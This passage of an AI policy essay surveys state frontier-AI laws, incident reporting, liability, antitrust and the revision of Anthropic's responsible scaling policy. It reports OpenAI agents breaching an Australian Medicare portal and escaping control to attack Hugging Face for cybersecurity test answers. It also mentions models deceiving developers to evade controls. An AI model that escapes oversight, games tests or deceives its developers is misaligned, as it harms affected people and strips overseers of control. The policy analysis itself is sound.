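| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
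| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's new office can also write rules, so the state could tighten its requirements without passing another law. For now, neither state sets a minimum security standard, makes models pass a safety test, or requires an off switch. SB 53 doesn't fund safety research either. It does plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state finds the money. CalCompute would be similar to the national research cloud that Muehlhauser thought unhelpful.

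The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the leading developers are far larger. In an early dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026). Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them some reason to commit to less.

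### Would anyone have told Australia?

The tenth idea is to make companies report certain incidents, including close calls, to a regulator that could keep many of the reports confidential. The regulator could spot a pattern across several companies before it led to a disaster. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the regulator is acting on the reports.

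In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little human direction, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

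SB 53 was already in force, but it probably wouldn't have helped. The California Legislature limited "critical safety incidents" to four cases:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
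- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A breach with minor effects could qualify only under the last case, and a company's lawyers would have ample room to dispute whether it did. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't count under the first case until somebody is hurt, although an early report would be meant to prevent that harm. California's reports go to a state office, which may pass them to the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

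Muehlhauser named both aviation and data breaches as models for incident reporting. Under a confidential system for near misses, like aviation's, an American regulator would have learned of the Medicare breach. But Australia needed the kind of notice that data-breach laws commonly require companies to give people whose data they exposed.

A reporting deadline is also useless if the company hasn't noticed the incident. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored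 or missed signs of the agents' escape for weeks. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Under both state laws, the deadline runs from when the developer identifies an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report.

The best argument for Muehlhauser's proposal is the number of incidents that stayed private. OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Xinhua it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. A broad duty to report would have informed a regulator of all of them without revealing the company's weaknesses to the public. Instead, Bonta had to issue subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Fifteen states also joined a coalition demanding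 information about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI has since said it is isolating its tests better and adding more monitoring. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

### Making developers pay

The eleventh idea is to clarify when developers are liable for concrete harm, especially physical or financial harm, including harm from negligent security. Muehlhauser wanted the rules to cover models that take actions themselves. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it usually knows better than an official which precautions are worth the money.

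Liability works badly for the largest accidents because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but if the developer is worth $1 trillion, its expected payment is only $1 billion. A company that cared only about money would therefore spend far too little on prevention. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction. It is better suited to moderately bad accidents, though the precautions it encourages may also prevent some worse ones.

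The law on AI liability is still unsettled. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that ChatGPT is a defective product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that product liability law was made for physical goods, while a chatbot's output varies with every conversation.

Bonta chose the law of public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of OpenAI's two main entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. But a court might count far more violations, for example by counting each person misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders he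 wants, which would make OpenAI change its practices, could matter much more than the fines.

In November 2026 four non-profits went further and sued to stop five companies from developing advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They are asking a court to use a power close to the one Muehlhauser would have given a licensing agency. Judges would be poorly suited to that job, since they have no technical staff and see only the cases somebody brings.

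### When does cooperation become a cartel?

The ninth idea is a narrow antitrust safe harbour, a legal guarantee that certain kinds of cooperation on safety and security don't break competition law. Suppose two companies agree to hold back their next models until both have passed a safety test. This might benefit the public, but it would also resemble a cartel, because rivals would be agreeing to keep a better product off the market. Muehlhauser thought companies would cooperate more if the rules clearly allowed it. He added that the exemption would need careful limits. Without them, large companies could use safety as an excuse to divide up the market.

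AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that AI chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, claiming that they had coordinated to slow AI development. The alleged agreement consists of their leaders' public support for a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

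The lawsuit makes Muehlhauser's worry more credible, but it is weak evidence that the law forbids this kind of cooperation, because anyone can file a suit. American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, so publicly calling for a government-led slowdown is much safer than privately agreeing on release dates. Still, companies may avoid useful conversations because they don't want to pay for years of litigation.

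Most of the antitrust specialists the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue, and regulators can withdraw it if companies abuse it, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers. The government has used both before, for sharing information about cyber threats. The antitrust agencies issued guidance in 2014, and Congress passed an exemption the next year.

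A safe harbour could sensibly start with information about security. None of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed disagreed that AI companies should share it, whereas notifying rivals before deploying a powerful model was the least popular of the 50 practices in the survey. A safe harbour limited to security information would be easy to defend, but it wouldn't cover a joint delay, for which companies most need legal protection.

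### Will Congress override the states?

Congress may replace the state laws before anyone knows whether they work. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States were still adding rules at the time. A frontier safety bill had just passed in Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

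Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The sponsors narrowed the part that overrides state law but still wanted one national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk, according to another statement on Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

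On audits, the bill is closer to Muehlhauser's list than either state law is. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The audits might not make up for this if the auditors are lenient, because employees are often the only other people who know what a company is doing.

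Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger draft bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

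California and New York both allow for a federal standard on incident reports. California's SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and the law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. Congress could therefore set up national reporting without overriding the rest of either law.

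## What are if-then commitments, and why did Karnofsky revise them?

California and New York now require safety frameworks, and the best-known of these follow a pattern that Karnofsky helped develop with METR in 2023. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment reduces the pattern to one rule: if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or further development until protections Y are in place.

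Karnofsky thought an if-then commitment could win support from people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous. It would lead to strong protections soon if dangerous models arrive next year, as some expect, but would require little more than some testing if they are decades away.

### From tripwire to delay

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and hardly any of those people want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work would give that expertise to anyone who wanted to make them.

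A tripwire capability triggers the "then" part of the rule. Karnofsky set the tripwire at the point where the model's advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe with such a weapon. As an illustration, he used a chance greater than 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If ten such people tried independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

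Nobody can test for this directly, because the experiment would involve novices making and releasing real weapons. Evaluators have to use substitutes. They can give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. They can have a human expert play the part of the model, to learn where advice matters most. Or they can quiz the model on the relevant science, which is quick and cheap and was the usual method in 2024.

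A quiz is much easier than coaching a novice, so a model that fails the quiz probably can't coach a novice either, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. Passing is less informative, because the model might be dangerous or might only have memorised similar questions.

Because the tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggested a buffer, with the protections required once a model seems to be nearing the tripwire. Under Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy (RSP), from September 2023, the company would test again whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold, and its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer. If a model just passed at 1 unit of effective compute, the next test would come at 4 units and the danger should come no earlier than 6. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. The changelog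 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of testing was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be.

Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer must reliably stop even determined customers from getting the dangerous advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists get the model weights. A red team can test the first protection by trying to break the safeguards. Security for the weights is harder to certify because a single weakness can defeat it. According to Karnofsky, a developer that can't provide both protections shouldn't deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

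### Six tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, followed this up in December with six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of these kinds
- making professional persuasion far more effective for each dollar spent
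- greatly improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating research on AI itself

Karnofsky looked for threats with a non-trivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. The protections also had to be difficult to put in place, because if a cheap fix exists, companies can apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. Fraud might not qualify, since banks could improve their defences after the first incidents and prevent most of the damage.

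Karnofsky also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes one, no better test remains to show that it's safe, so the developer should assume it may well have the tripwire capability. He called the list a sketch and expected further analysis to change it.

### The route to regulation, and the way out

Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as prototypes for laws. Over the next year or two, more companies would publish them and find out which tests and protections were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Regulators could then enforce the parts that worked, perhaps as soon as two years after the paper. He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and he thought the law should eventually be stricter than anything developers would choose for themselves.

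He also conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that the risks people worry about today may turn out to be the wrong ones.

Careless companies might also overtake careful ones that kept their commitments. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitment if a rival that wasn't following similar rules was close to building more capable models. In METR's version, a company using the clause would have to raise an alarm by telling its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that nobody would need the clause soon, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in if-then commitments.

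### What the old policy achieved

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Karnofsky, by then an employee, had led the drafting and had been pushing for the change for about a year. He published an account of the change the same day, speaking for himself and not the company.

Karnofsky gave the old policy most credit for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The policy required strong protection against jailbreaks once Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help novices with weapons. Largely because of this requirement, Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Many other teams then had to fit the classifiers into products, keep running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky doubted that these busy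 teams would all have cooperated without a public goal that management supported. But he wasn't sure the result was worth so much effort.

Anthropic (2026) agrees about the classifiers and adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. Some companies have also built similar classifiers.

Security was a more mixed success. Anthropic expanded its security work and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But Karnofsky worried that the focus on weights had drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop a sophisticated employee with authorised access. Anthropic amended the policy to exclude such insiders in May 2025, the same month it announced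 that its protections were active. It reasoned that dangerous advice was more likely to spread through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but a commitment doesn't bind a company tightly if the company can redefine the standard just before it has to meet it.

### Targets nobody could reach

The old policy's higher tiers were a bigger problem. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, but people generally took them to require protection against hackers working for a state. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. RAND, the think tank whose security levels many companies use, considers its highest level "currently not possible".

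Karnofsky had expected companies to refuse any commitment they couldn't keep, and thought ambitious targets would at least get them started. Instead, the targets were so daunting that the urgency disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste their time, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

The policy also put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause alone, at great cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Still, two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, for automating AI research. It admitted that this was becoming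 harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

### The grey zone

The 2024 paper treats a tripwire as something a model has or hasn't crossed, with a buffer for uncertainty. Karnofsky came to think there is a wide "grey zone" in which a developer can't make a convincing case either that the risk is low or that it's high.

Anthropic had been in that zone for nine months. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and in May 2025 it switched on its protections against weapons misuse. It then supported a large trial to measure how much its models helped people with laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and more capable models came out before the study finished.

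The grey zone is a small problem for a rule that only requires easy precautions, since a company can adopt them just in case, but a much bigger problem for a rule that requires a pause. The pausing company can't convince governments or competitors that there is an emergency, so its competitors carry on and it loses ground. The escape clause fails for the same reason. A company can hardly announce that its work is immediately dangerous when it doesn't know whether that's true, and Karnofsky expected that nobody would act on such an announcement.

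### What replaced the implied pause

Version 3.0 splits the old policy into three parts. One part recommends industry-wide protections that Anthropic thinks would keep risk low if every frontier developer adopted them. For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

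The second part is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky compared it to running a 5K, where he runs faster if he tries for a personal record than a world record. Anthropic can change the goals and grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks and comparing that system with the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them.

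Finally, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover the more dangerous models that the company uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If an important part of that argument is that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case on misaligned models into separate claims and lists ways those claims could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

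Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models:

- It has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can show that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. It will delay until its own protections are as good.

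Both depend on evidence about other companies' secret work, which Karnofsky admits is very hard to get. Neither covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are at about the same level and at least one is careless.

### A broken promise?

Critics of the change can cite Anthropic's October 2024 description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Karnofsky's Carnegie paper also listed Anthropic among the companies that had promised to pause as needed. Some people asked him what commitments were worth if a company could revise them at any time, and whether Anthropic was inviting a race to the bottom by being the first to back out. One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was sadder that Karnofsky was, in the commenter's view, shirking responsibility on government regulation.

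Karnofsky replied that a substantial voluntary pause by companies was never a core goal. He had wanted to make companies work urgently on protections, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought embarrassment at missing a public target could achieve much of this without a threat to stop training. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding, although the policy had always allowed revisions and mentioned that competitors might not follow similar rules.

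He is right that the 2024 paper didn't rely on companies to restrain themselves forever, since it included an escape clause and called for regulation. But its definition of an if-then commitment included delay, and readers had good reason to take that part seriously. It's also hard to tell how much the threat of delay contributed to the work on jailbreaks, because Anthropic's staff had both a public goal and a rule that could hold up a launch. Karnofsky, who has seen it from the inside but is hardly neutral, thinks the goal was mostly responsible.

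Some readers wondered why Anthropic didn't keep the old policy until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this was reasonable, but preferred to change early and on principle. Dropping the commitment at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop their own promises whenever they became inconvenient. Until then, staff would have had two conflicting plans to follow.

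GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* praises the Roadmap and Risk Reports for adding transparency, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, and concludes that the overall effect depends on what Anthropic and other companies do next.

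So far, regulation has gone more as Karnofsky feared than as his 2024 timetable laid out. The laws in California and New York require frameworks, but he saw nothing close to a law requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. He now expects regulators to find it easier to require what companies already do, which makes modest improvements inside companies more valuable.

### The threshold arrives

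Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 explicitly stated that the company may pause even when no rule requires it, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, changed the threshold for automated AI research, the last of Karnofsky's six tripwires.

One way to reach that threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because AI is doing much of the research. Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the speed. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

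In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR, which saw the private version of the Risk Report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. This is another grey-zone case, and here the outside reviewers had far more information than the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

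On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that it didn't say which models or how much acceleration it expected from them. Karnofsky had understood crossing a similar threshold in the old policy to mean a pause or slowdown. Under the new policy, no delay follows automatically. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic removed the requirement to slow down nine months before it would have applied. Karnofsky had said in February that this point might come fairly soon and that he wanted to change the policy before it did.

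Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had since paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without a rigid promise. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether it does so too early.

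Anthropic may soon change the policy again. In a filing quoted by the Chinese news report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026), it said it was considering a revision to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

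### If several labs agreed

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a shared version of the if-then rule on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise them over time. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

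The limits would bind several labs at once, so a careful lab could wait without falling behind. The risk of falling behind was the main reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own implied pause. But it would be hard to get every company to sign. Karnofsky doubts that the race is mainly a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. An agreement that left them out would need its own escape clause, and any private deal to hold back products could raise antitrust problems. Amodei's legislative plan would avoid both problems if Congress passed it, at least for American companies.

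The labs would also need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is much easier to calculate than a novice's chance of making a weapon, but it is a much less direct measure of the danger. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered to collaborate and published his company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it could also lead labs to do more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.
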